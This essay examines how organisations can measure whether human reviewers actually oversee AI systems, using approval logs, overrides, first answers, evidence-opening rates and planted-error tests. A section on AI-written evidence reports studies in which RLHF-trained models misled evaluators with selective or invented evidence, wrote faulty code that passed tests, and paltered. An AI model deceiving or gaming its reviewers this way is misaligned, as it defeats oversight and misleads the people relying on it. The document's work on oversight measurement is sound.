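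Disagreement can also shift from rejected prompts to interruptions, which the approval log doesn't record. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) first reported that experienced users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about twice as often as new users. They also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that people stop approving every step and start watching for trouble instead. An organisation that counted only rejected prompts would record these users as no longer disagreeing.

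I'd be wary of reading the rise from 5% to 9% as proof of vigilance, though.

Without a prompt at every step, a turn probably contains more actions, so interruptions per action may not have risen. Interruptions also aren't always disagreements. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users had got what they needed and wanted to take the next step themselves.

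In the same study, Anthropic's own staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Complacency might explain part of the drop, but people should intervene less when the agent makes fewer mistakes.

### Whether overrides land on errors

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see whether people override a tool when it is wrong. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which calls to investigate. From August 2016, a tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20 and flagged the most worrying calls for investigation. Workers needed a supervisor's approval to leave a flagged call uninvestigated. For a time, the software misread some inputs, often as zeros, so some of the scores it showed were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato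 and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with the workers' decisions.

Workers investigated 66% of the flagged calls and overrode the flag on the other 34%. They overrode mistaken flags 43% of the time, which is not much more often than flags overall. If a mistaken flag counts as a bad proposal, the detection rate was 43% and the false rejection rate was a little under 34%. d′ would be about 0.2 if very few flags were mistaken, and only about 0.5 even if half were, which is surely too many.

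The workers were better at noticing risk that the tool had missed. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Their concern seems to have been justified, since the agency provided services in more than half of the underrated calls they investigated, compared with 15% of the others they investigated.

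"Mistaken" here means that the tool miscalculated, not that it was wrong about the child. The county expected workers to weigh things that the tool ignored, such as what the caller said, so overriding a correct flag wasn't necessarily an error. The low d′ therefore probably understates the workers' judgment. Unlike many reviewers, they could also look up the original records and had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired afterwards would do as well.

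An overall rate can stay the same while the decisions behind it change. The county's workers investigated about 45% of calls both before and after the tool arrived, probably because the agency investigates as many as its resources allow. But among the calls that the tool should have flagged, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

Evidence from bail judges is less encouraging. In one large mid-Atlantic city, an algorithm recommends whether to release or detain a defendant before trial, and the judge may override it for any reason. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases before 62 judges. The judges overrode about 12% of the recommendations to release and more than half of those to detain, or 18% overall.

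To judge the overrides, the researchers had to deal with missing outcomes. A defendant in jail can't miss a court date or commit a new crime, so nobody learns whether detention was necessary. Because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, the defendants released by lenient judges give an idea of how those detained by strict judges would have behaved. The researchers then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a lenient judge didn't look unskilled merely for releasing more people. Like d′, this comparison separates skill from strictness.

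They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges did no better than random. On average, the overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Without the random assignment, the same data would have been compatible with anything from 0% to 98% of the judges doing worse than the algorithm.

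The good and bad judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so monitoring disagreement rates would not have distinguished them. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. The weaker judges gave too much weight to details such as an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release.

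The European Union's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves decisions. Judges who overrode 18% of recommendations were active, but by this definition nine in ten of them weren't providing meaningful oversight. Frequent disagreement can even be a bad sign. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which managers who often overrode a hiring recommendation made worse hires.

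The comparison with the algorithm is fair to the judges because the law gave them the same narrow aim of preventing missed court dates and new offences. The comparison would be much less fair to the hotline workers, who had other things to consider.

Reviewers can also often disagree with an AI system without responding to the fault they are there to catch. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, most of them at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, ran an experiment in which 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system that was either fair or biased. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that the participants largely ignored the advice. EU Policy Lab (2025) added that they were just as likely to follow it whether or not the system was designed to be fair.

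On discrimination, then, these reviewers resembled the random team. They may have had little evidence of it, however, because a single biased recommendation can look reasonable. The bias may become visible only when someone compares the recommendations for many candidates, in which case reviewing them one at a time is unlikely to reveal it.

### What it costs to disagree

Poland's job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. Counsellors could change the profile, but according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, they did so in fewer than 1 case in 100.

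Counsellors more likely accepted the software's results because they felt an override wasn't worth the time or trouble than because they trusted the software. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that in the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% concluded that the system should change.

The log may also have missed some of the counsellors' disagreement. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, a study of the scheme, describes how counsellors interviewed people and then chose among preset answers in the software. The ministry advised them to hide those options from interviewees. A counsellor who expected an unfair profile could have chosen different answers, and the log would then show no override.

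Other burdens also discourage reviewers from recording disagreement. In Allegheny County, overriding a flag required a supervisor's approval. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reported on research which found that doctors who disagree with AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. If doctors come to believe this, they may record fewer disagreements even though their opinions haven't changed.

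When a doctor prescribes electronically, the software may warn about an allergy or an interaction with another drug, and the doctor can usually dismiss the warning with a click or two. A 2006 review led by Heleen van der Sijs found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these drug-safety alerts. Such high rates aren't good evidence of independent judgment, because overriding an alert is so easy. They can be partly justified, since many alerts are irrelevant to the patient. When Karen Nanji and colleagues examined alerts for outpatients in 2014, they judged about half of the overrides appropriate.

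Suppose that 5 of every 100 alerts matter and a doctor dismisses 90 without reading them. On average, the doctor accepts 10% of the important alerts and 10% of the unimportant ones. The disagreement rate is 90%, but d′ is zero, as it was for the random team with a 3% disagreement rate. Repetition seems to make the problem worse. *From model failure to system harm*, a paper on the safety of healthcare AI, notes that clinicians accept fewer alerts as notifications repeat.

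Tired reviewers probably tend to choose whichever answer takes the least effort, so an organisation should work out which answer that is before it interprets the disagreement rate. It is usually "approve" on a permission prompt and "dismiss" on a drug alert. A quota for rejections wouldn't help much, because a reviewer can meet it by rejecting actions at random.

### Recording the reviewer's own answer first

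Agreement is also hard to interpret because a reviewer who agrees with the AI may have been swayed by it or may have reached the same answer independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* separated these possibilities by comparing consultations in which doctors saw the AI's suggested diagnosis with others in which the AI produced a suggestion but doctors never saw it.

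When the AI was wrong and the doctors could see its suggestion, they gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the suggestion was hidden, they still gave that diagnosis in 19 of 47 (40%), so not all of the 57% is overreliance. People and machines often find the same cases difficult and make the same mistakes. At face value, the AI's influence accounts for only the difference of about 17 percentage points, and the study was too small to rule out chance even for that.

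A more direct method is to record the reviewer's own answer before revealing the AI's. The reviewer studies the case and commits to a decision, the software shows the AI's recommendation, and the reviewer then makes a final decision. With all three answers in the log, an analyst can calculate how often the reviewer gives way:

switch fraction = cases in which the reviewer moved to the AI's answer / cases in which the reviewer's first answer differed from the AI's

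For numerical answers there is a finer measure:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (AI's answer − first answer)

Suppose a reviewer values a damaged car at $10,000, the AI suggests $14,000 and the reviewer settles on $13,000. The weight of advice is 3,000 / 4,000, or 0.75. A value of 0 means the reviewer ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The measure is undefined when the AI's suggestion matches the reviewer's first estimate, and it can be extreme when the two are close. If the AI had suggested $10,100 and the reviewer had settled on $10,500 after a second look, the result would be 5. Analysts therefore often leave out near-matches or limit values to the range from 0 to 1.

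A high switch fraction isn't necessarily bad. For *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) asked 13 clinicians to diagnose 100 ear images, first alone and then with an AI's predictions. In 499 of the 1,300 assessments, the clinician's initial main diagnosis differed from the AI's. Clinicians switched to the AI's answer in 395 of those, a switch fraction of 79%. Professors switched in 66% of such cases, senior residents in 84% and junior residents in 80%.

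The AI's main diagnosis was right for 95% of the images. With its help, the professors reached 90%, the senior residents 94% and the junior residents 87%. All three groups had improved greatly, but all would have scored higher by copying the AI every time. On these images, the professors' greater independence lowered their accuracy. The useful comparison is therefore between the switch fraction when the AI is right and the fraction when it is wrong. A reviewer with genuine judgment switches much more often when the AI is right.

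The ear study is also a flawed measure of the AI's influence, because three months passed between the two readings. Clinicians don't always agree with themselves, so some would have changed their diagnosis without any AI. Recording a clinician's answer moments before showing them the AI's largely avoids this problem.

### An AI that gets steadily worse

Some designers hope that answering first will also make people better reviewers, since they have to think before the AI can sway them. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students. Each classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with recommendations from an AI they had been told was 96% accurate. It was actually right 90% of the time in the first block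 of ten recordings, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and 0% in the last. Half of the participants saw the recommendation before answering, while the other half answered first and could revise after seeing it.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. There were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong, so participants in the last block followed it 42% of the time. In that block, participants who answered before seeing the AI's answer were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The researchers had predicted the opposite. With 24 people in each group, the trial is too small to show that answering first does harm, but it gives no reason to rely on it as a safeguard.

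The participants' recorded first answers didn't become significantly less accurate as the AI got worse, so the participants could still hear the difference between normal and abnormal hearts. But they became less confident in those answers, and many abandoned correct ones. The researchers tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI. Without the first answers, it would have been easy to blame the errors on a lack of skill and order more training in heart sounds.

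Only 12.5% of participants mentioned unprompted that the AI was failing, and 37.5% did when asked directly whether the system had changed. But the published averages imply that their pooled rate of disagreement with the AI at least doubled, from somewhere between 9% and 29% of cases in the first block to 58% in the last. A hospital that tracked this rate across all its doctors could have noticed the malfunction even though most of the doctors hadn't. Changes in the disagreement rate over time may be more useful than its level, at least when the same people review the same kind of case.

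The experiment made the failure unusually steep. In the last block, the researchers also mismatched the sound and the picture, which may have confused people or tipped them off. A real system is more likely to fail gradually or only on certain patients, so the rise in disagreement would be smaller and harder to separate from noise.

### Using first answers on a sample

Answering first on every case would be slow, but an organisation can do it for a random sample. Suppose the invented team's proposals are decisions with a few fixed options, such as whether to pay a claim, and that it uses the method for 500 of them. About 10 will be bad. The results might look like this:

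| | Bad proposals (10) | Good proposals (490) |
|---|---|---|
| First answer disagrees with the AI | 6 | 34 |
| Final answer disagrees with the AI | 3 | 12 |
| Switch fraction | 50% | 65% |

The final answers match the team's usual performance, with a 3% disagreement rate and a 30% detection rate. But the first answers would have stopped 60% of the bad proposals, so the reviewers defer to the AI on half of the bad proposals they recognise. Their deference also saves 22 good proposals from rejection, so telling them to ignore the AI would have a downside. It might be sensible to have a second reviewer check the 40 cases, out of 500, in which the first answer differs from the AI's.

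The organisation can also use the recorded first answers to track how well its reviewers perform without help. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, recommends periodically auditing unassisted performance, monitoring disagreement, and documenting the reasons for accepting or rejecting the AI's advice.

The method is much better suited to decisions that reviewers can make without seeing the AI's answer, such as whether to pay a claim, than to approving a coding agent's commands, which nobody can judge before seeing them. Reviewers may also behave differently on sampled cases, because having to give an answer makes them examine cases they might otherwise have approved at a glance. Ten bad proposals are also too few for a precise estimate. Detecting six of them is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%, so the team would need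 many months of samples, or a supply of proposals already known to be bad.

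## Whether reviewers open the evidence

A reviewer may spend four minutes on a proposal but read the wrong file. Suppose the AI system proposes that the invented team pay a supplier $500. The approval screen links to the invoice, the purchase order, the delivery record, the supplier's file, the payment history and a long email thread. If the goods never arrived, only the delivery record shows it. A reviewer who reads only the email thread, even all of it, will approve the payment, just like one who opened no files.

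Reading the thread still raises the team's evidence-opening rate, because opening any item counts. A stricter measure is the share of decisive items that the reviewer opened before deciding, where an item is decisive if it could reveal an error in that kind of proposal.

### Listing the decisive items

An organisation can list the decisive items of evidence by first listing the ways a proposal can be bad. It can find most of these faults in past reversals, incidents and correct rejections. Someone who knows the work then writes down where each fault would show in the evidence.

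| Fault in the payment | Items that reveal it |
|---|---|
| The supplier charged more than agreed | Invoice and purchase order |
| The goods never arrived | Delivery record |
| The money would go to the wrong account | Invoice and supplier's file |
| The company has already paid | Invoice and payment history |

The table lists five items as decisive and omits the email thread. It also shows that reviewers must compare items to detect most of these faults. For example, an inflated invoice looks normal until the reviewer compares it with the purchase order.

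The analyst should finish the list of decisive items before looking at any reviewer's log. In hindsight, an analyst can nearly always find some file that would have revealed an error, and a reviewer who skipped it then looks negligent even if nobody had thought the file important. It also helps to give a few competent people a faulty example and its decisive items. If they can't find the fault, the evidence is inadequate and the reviewers aren't to blame for missing it.

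Two reviewers can open the same average share of decisive items but differ in how many errors they catch. Suppose one reviewer opens all five decisive items on 40% of proposals and none on the rest, while a colleague opens two at random on every proposal. Both average 40%, and both see any single item, such as the delivery record, on 40% of proposals. But the colleague opens both the invoice and the purchase order on only 10% of proposals, and will miss far more inflated invoices because spotting one requires comparing the two. The complete-check rate, the share of reviews in which the reviewer opened every decisive item, is 40% for the first reviewer and zero for the colleague.

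The log should also record when the reviewer opened each item. Some reviewers click "reject" on instinct and then open a file to find something to write in the reason box. Only items they opened before the first click can have affected the decision. Recording the time spent on each item also helps, because the reading floor applies to a single file as well as to a whole proposal.

Suppose the invented team's log shows that reviewers opened every decisive item in 3,210 of the 10,000 reviews, namely the 300 rejections and the 2,910 approvals that took four minutes or more. They opened nothing in the other 6,790. If bad proposals are equally common in both groups, reviewers opened the evidence for about 64 of the 200 bad proposals and rejected 60 of them. Teaching reviewers to read evidence better would catch about 4 more bad proposals a month, but they would still approve about 136 without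 opening the evidence.

This calculation assumes that the faults aren't visible in the proposal itself. It also fails if reviewers open the evidence because something looks wrong, since bad proposals would then be more common among those whose evidence they open.

### How much checking is reasonable

The reviewers who let those 136 through may not have been complacent. In 2000 Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to inferring complacency from missed errors, a common practice in research on pilots and control-room operators. A person who has to watch several instruments can't watch them all at once, so they may miss a fault on one while properly looking at another, even if they divided their attention as well as anyone could. To show complacency, an investigator first has to work out how much checking was reasonable and then show that the person did less.

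Moray and Inagaki also worried about blame. They wrote that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design", as quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on safety investigations. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) raise a related problem in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*. Explaining a missed error by complacency is somewhat circular if complacency is defined as whatever leads to a missed error and the missed error is the only sign of it. The alternative they describe is to compare people's rate of checking with an optimal rate.

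For a single proposal, a simple rule gives that standard. A check is worth making if

chance of a bad proposal × chance that the check reveals it × loss avoided > cost of the check

Suppose that 2% of payments are bad, that the delivery record reveals half of the bad ones, and that stopping a bad payment saves $500. Opening the record then saves an average of 2% × 50% × $500 = $5. If the check takes three minutes and the reviewer's time costs $60 an hour, it costs $3, so the reviewer should open the record. If only 0.5% of payments are bad, the average saving is $1.25 and the reviewer should skip the check. The saving equals the cost when 1.2% of payments are bad.

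The rule can also justify stopping partway. Once the reviewer has seen that the delivery record is fine, the chance that the payment is bad drops from 2% to about 1%. Opening a second item that would reveal half of the remaining faults is then worth only about $2.53, less than the $3 it costs. A reviewer who opens one item and then approves is therefore following the rule, even though the log shows an incomplete check.

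A low detection rate doesn't always mean reviewers were careless, either. Suppose 110 of the team's 200 bad proposals are among 1,000 payments to new suppliers, the other 90 are among 9,000 payments to old ones, and the delivery record is the only check available. Opening it gains $27.50 for a new supplier and $2.50 for an old one. Reviewers who follow the rule will skip no worthwhile checks, but they will open the evidence for only 10% of proposals and stop 55 of the 200 bad ones. Their detection rate will be 27.5%, slightly below the invented team's.

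Better software can make checking cheaper. If the delivery record were one click away with the relevant line highlighted, the check might cost $1 and would be worth making even at 0.5%. Incentives also matter, because the reviewer spends three minutes protecting the organisation's $500. A reviewer who has a daily quota and never learns what happened to a payment has little reason to open the evidence. Moray and Inagaki's point about design applies well to this reviewer, whose employer could get more of the evidence opened by lowering the quota.

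The rule leaves out the harm done when a check leads the reviewer to stop a good proposal by mistake, though an analyst can add that harm to the cost. The rule also needs an estimate of how many proposals are bad, and a team that skips a whole class of proposals will stop learning about that class. Fully checking a small random sample from every class solves this. Rare disasters need separate treatment, since a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $500,000 justifies a $25 check at the same 50% chance of success, even though a reviewer could make that check for years without finding anything.

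### Checks made and checks needed

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) compared the checks people made with the checks they needed to make. In their experiment, 24 participants supervised a simulated process-control system with help from an automated aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. To verify a diagnosis, participants had to look up system readings, and the researchers had worked out beforehand which readings each diagnosis required. Some participants encountered wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that the aid could fail. Those who had encountered wrong diagnoses checked significantly more of the required readings. About a fifth of all participants later accepted a false diagnosis, and incomplete checking was more common among these participants than among the rest.

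The standard in this experiment is stricter than the value-of-checking rule because it counts everything needed to verify a diagnosis, however much effort that takes. The difference is probably small in a laboratory where a reading takes one click, but it could be large in an office. A reviewer who doesn't check everything therefore isn't necessarily complacent.

A companion study from the same year suggests that training helps only with the kind of failure it includes. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, used a simulated spacecraft life-support system. During training, half of the participants saw the diagnostic aid fail to raise an alarm, but none saw it give a wrong diagnosis. The first time the aid missed a fault in the main session, 18% of those who had experienced such failures also missed it, compared with 80% of the others. But the two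 groups were equally poor at verifying diagnoses. On average they opened 60% of the relevant readings, and 74% accepted a false diagnosis at the end.

The most useful result for an organisation is that the share of decisive items participants opened on good proposals predicted who would stop a bad one. The aid correctly diagnosed the first nine faults of the session. On these, participants who later caught the false diagnosis opened 89% of the relevant readings, and those who later missed it opened 49%. Nearly all proposals are good, so an organisation can use this measure without a supply of known errors. However, the percentages imply that only about six people caught the false diagnosis, so the 89% could easily have been different with another group.

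The prediction also seems to fail when nearly everyone opens nearly all the evidence. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, ran a similar simulation with 56 engineering students, 42 of whom had an aid. Verifying a diagnosis took two readings in the simplest cases, three or four in harder ones, and two readings plus two active tests of the system for the most complex faults. Readings counted only if the participant opened them before ordering a repair.

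The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. Over the 18 correct diagnoses, participants gradually stopped opening readings that were merely useful, but they kept opening about 94% of the necessary ones. They were mostly getting more efficient, though a count of clicks alone would have made them look careless. The necessary checks they skipped were usually the laborious ones. The share of necessary steps they completed fell from 98% for the simplest faults to 91% for the most complex, and those with the most automated aid tended to leave out the active tests.

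When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 students using it accepted the diagnosis, despite an explicit warning to check. The fault was easy enough to find that 13 of the 14 students working without an aid identified it. Of the 18 who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading needed to disprove it.

Those who caught the error slowed down sharply when the readings contradicted the aid, while those who missed it spent their usual time on each reading. The two groups had been equally fast before the error, so a ranking by average time would not have distinguished them.

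In a second experiment with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation just after the wrong diagnosis and asked people what they had seen. Eleven had accepted the diagnosis. Six of them hadn't opened everything they needed. The other five had opened it all, but four of them couldn't correctly report what the readings showed. Three of those four said the nitrogen flow was at its standard level when it was much lower. Only one of the eleven had noticed the contradiction and followed the aid anyway. Of the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, 73 could recall all the necessary readings they had checked.

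An organisation could copy this method by asking a reviewer, right after an approval, what the delivery record said. The questions would need to be rare and unannounced, or reviewers would start memorising details just to answer them.

The second experiment also tested early exposure to failure. Half of the students saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Two of those 44 accepted a later wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had seen no early failure. Students who had seen the early failure also opened more of the necessary readings throughout four blocks of work (97% compared with 92%), even though their trust in the aid gradually recovered.

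These results are in tension with a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concluded that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. The findings are compatible if "prevent" means "eliminate", since some people still followed the aid after seeing it fail. The review also found that complacency arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention. The students had two side tasks and worked for a few hours. Reviewers who have many other tasks and have seen months of correct proposals might lose the benefit of an early failure much sooner.

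### When a warning produces more clicks

Many organisations will prefer to put a warning on the screen, because showing people failures takes effort. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested two such warnings with 93 participants, mostly psychology students, who played human-resources staff. For each of two jobs, participants had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants using a supposedly AI-based dashboard.

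The dashboard's front page rated all ten applicants. Participants could also open an overview of each applicant, pages with more detail on education, abilities and personality, and transcripts of a chatbot interview. The researchers built three errors into the ratings for each job. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one whose academic title it failed to recognise. Participants could discover these errors only on the overviews and detail pages.

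A control group learned only how the dashboard worked. A second group also read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check all relevant information. A third read that data-protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain it afterwards. Each cell in the table shows the average for the first job, then the second.

| | Control | Warned of errors | Told of responsibility |
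|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds on overviews | 234 / 285 | 121 / 244 | 207 / 269 |
| Seconds on detail pages | 48 / 44 | 74 / 61 | 55 / 48 |
| Seconds on transcripts | 27 / 15 | 36 / 32 | 24 / 18 |
| Clicks on overviews | 27.5 / 28.9 | 33.3 / 34.8 | 32.0 / 34.5 |
| Clicks on detail pages | 12.5 / 13.7 | 22.1 / 21.4 | 14.5 / 12.1 |
| Clicks on transcripts | 1.7 / 1.3 | 3.1 / 2.9 | 1.8 / 1.9 |
| Overviews visited | 7.4 / 8.3 | 8.1 / 8.6 | 7.4 / 8.2 |
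| Detail pages visited | 8.3 / 8.4 | 15.2 / 14.8 | 10.5 / 9.9 |
| Transcripts visited | 1.4 / 1.2 | 2.8 / 2.3 | 1.7 / 1.8 |
| Good applicants chosen (of 5) | 4.10 / 4.46 | 4.39 / 4.39 | 4.16 / 4.19 |

People who read about possible errors checked more than the control group, though most of the differences were not statistically significant. For the first job, they visited significantly more detail pages. For the second, they visited significantly more transcripts, clicked on them more and spent more time on them. The reminder about responsibility had no significant effect on checking, which is discouraging for any organisation that relies on a line such as "you are accountable for this decision".

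The extra checking didn't lead to significantly better choices in either task. One reason may be that the groups were already choosing more than four of the five best applicants, which left little room to improve. Another may be that the clearest increase in checking in the second task was for the transcripts, which weren't decisive items because they couldn't reveal the built-in errors.

The warning did make people more confident in their decisions, which they rated at 4.26 out of 5, compared with 3.72 in the control group. A reviewer's feeling of having been thorough is therefore weak evidence that the decision was better.

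Across participants, however, more checking went with better choices. The number of good applicants chosen had correlations of 0.28 to 0.49 with the time, clicks and visits on the overviews and detail pages, but only 0.12 to 0.23 with those on the transcripts. This pattern supports counting only decisive items. But even a correlation of 0.49 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation, and it may partly reflect able or interested people who both check more and choose better. The warning raised checking without improving choices, so an organisation shouldn't assume that getting reviewers to open more evidence will reduce errors.

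Kupfer and colleagues also removed four participants who were unusually fast in both tasks, which raises the same doubt as the exclusions in Zhang and colleagues' avatar study.

### What the click log misses

The log can show that a file was on the screen, but neither the log nor eye tracking can show that the reviewer took it in. Manzey and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens that tracked pilots' eyes in a flight simulator. Pilots looked at the indicator for the automation's mode and still made errors about the mode. Merritt and colleagues review eye-tracking research in which operators who missed automation failures did tend to look less at the relevant part of the screen. But they also describe two attempts to cure complacency by moving the monitoring task to the centre of the screen, and neither worked.

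Some careful reviews leave no clicks, because the approval screen already displays the evidence, such as a delivery record next to the payment. The simulations avoided this problem by hiding each reading until the participant clicked on it and hiding it again after ten seconds. That is fine in a laboratory, but it slows checking in a real queue. If each of five items takes 5 seconds to load, fully checking the invented team's 10,000 proposals adds about 69 hours of waiting a month. By the value-of-checking rule, the delay will also make some checks no longer worthwhile, so an organisation could make reviews worse by trying to measure them precisely. It seems better to leave useful evidence in view and hide it only for a small random sample of proposals.

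Reviewers also check things elsewhere, such as by phoning the warehouse or looking up the order in another system, as the hotline workers in Allegheny County could with the original records. A low opening rate should therefore lead to a conversation about how the reviewer works before anyone accuses them. A high rate can also mislead, because reviewers who know their openings are being counted may open files only to raise the count.

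### Evidence that the AI wrote

Suppose the AI system mistakes another order's delivery for this order's and proposes the $500 payment. It also writes the reviewer a summary saying that the goods arrived on 4 March. The reviewer opens the summary, reads it carefully and finds that it agrees with the proposal. The log records that the reviewer checked the evidence, but the summary contains the same mistake as the proposal.

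Evidence is independent of a proposal if the mistake that made the proposal wrong wouldn't also have made the evidence wrong. Under the value-of-checking rule, evidence that isn't independent may not be worth opening. If the original delivery record reveals half of all bad payments and the AI's summary reveals only 5%, opening the summary saves an average of 2% × 5% × $500 = $0.50, less than the $3 the check costs.

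Original documents are better, although an AI system that chooses which ones to attach can leave out the one that matters. It is safest to have ordinary software use the order number to fetch the decisive items from a database the AI can't change. For the coding agent that wanted to delete old branches, the server's record of who last changed each branch is independent evidence, unlike the agent's assurance that nobody needs them. Test results fall somewhere in between. If the agent wrote both the program and its tests, the same misunderstanding of the task can affect both.

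*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, 2024) showed that people can accept persuasive but wrong answers even when they are trying to judge them. The study tested reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. People had a few minutes to judge the model's answers, before and after this training. The training didn't make the model better at the tasks, but people accepted its wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points for questions on a long text and 18 for programming problems. The trained model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and wrote faulty programs that still passed the evaluators' own tests.

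Those models are now well out of date, and the evaluators worked under tight time limits, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. But the cause of the effect isn't specific to those models. Training on approval rewards whatever wins approval, which can be a right answer or convincing evidence for a wrong one.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025), a later study, found a similar side effect in the language that models use. The same kind of training raised the share of answers with a perfect evaluator rating to more than 80%, a 48% increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, it also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading somebody with true statements. Paltering is especially hard for reviewers to catch because every fact they look up will be correct. But the study didn't test whether reviewers with the original documents approve more bad proposals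 when an AI also supplies a summary, which is what an organisation would most like to know.

In the meantime, an organisation can label each item in its log with who or what produced it. It can then calculate the share of decisive items that reviewers opened, first including the material that the AI wrote and then excluding it. If the share is 90% with that material and 20% without it, the reviewers are mostly checking the AI's proposals against the AI's own account of them.

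## Testing reviewers with planted errors

Of the 9,700 proposals that the hypothetical team approves each month, 140 are bad, and nobody knows which. Approval times, disagreements and opened files are only indirect evidence of how many errors get through, because the analyst has to compare them with a guess about what a careful reviewer would have done. Planted errors don't require that guess, because the tester knows which proposals are bad. A reviewer who approves one has missed the error, so the share of planted errors that reviewers stop is a direct estimate of the detection rate.

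Planting errors also gives a more precise estimate of the detection rate from fewer cases. When the organisation re-examined 300 random approvals, it found about 4 bad ones, so the detection rate could have been anywhere between 15% and 63%. If the team stops 30 of 100 planted errors, the estimate is 30%, with a 95% interval of about 22% to 40%.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) calls this method habituation testing. The UK's data-protection regulator advises something similar under the name "mystery shopping". Hsu and colleagues want banks to use habituation testing, along with the approval log, to establish how much autonomy an AI agent has in practice. If reviewers accept an agent's proposals by reflex, Hsu and colleagues would classify it as an agent that acts alone and asks for help when unsure, even if its settings require approval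 for every important action.

The 30% figure covers only planted errors. It applies to real errors only if the two kinds are alike and reviewers treat them alike, and most of the work in designing a test goes into meeting those conditions.

### Designing the test

A tester can start from the faults that real proposals have had, and write an easy and a hard version of each. For the supplier payments, they might look like this:

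| Fault | Easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier charged more than agreed | The order is for $500 and the invoice for $5,000 | The total matches the order, but for 8 items instead of 10 |
| The goods never arrived | There is no delivery record | The delivery record belongs to another order |
| The money would go to the wrong account | The account is in a stranger's name | Two digits of the account number are swapped |
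| The company has already paid | The payment history shows the same invoice number | The same invoice appears under a new number |

Planting both easy and hard errors helps to explain a low score. If the invented team examines three proposals in ten very well and approves the rest unread, it should stop about 30% of the easy errors and nearly as many of the hard ones. If it examines every proposal but not very well, it should stop most easy errors and few hard ones.

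The mix of easy and hard errors also affects the overall score. Suppose a team stops 60% of easy errors and 10% of hard ones. With 40 easy errors in a set of 100, it scores 30%, and with 80 easy ones it scores 50%. The tester should therefore report the two rates separately, or weight them to match the mix in real work. The tester can estimate that mix from past incidents, but these probably include too large a share of easy errors, because the organisation has no record of errors that nobody found.

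Before using a planted error, the tester should mix it with some good proposals and give them all to a few experts who have plenty of time to review them. If the experts approve the planted error, it doesn't meet the definition of a bad proposal, and a reviewer who approves it has done nothing wrong.

Planted errors should appear at random. If every hundredth proposal is a test, reviewers will soon learn when to pay attention. The software can instead give each position in the queue a 1% chance of holding a planted error, which also spreads the tests across reviewers, risk classes and times of day.

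The system has to block approved planted actions automatically, because sooner or later somebody will forget to cancel a planted payment. One method is to change only what the reviewer sees and leave the real, harmless proposal unchanged. The real proposal then has to go back into the queue, because the reviewer hasn't seen it. Rejections can also do damage. A reviewer who spots a false invoice may phone the supplier and accuse them of fraud, so it is safer to invent the supplier.

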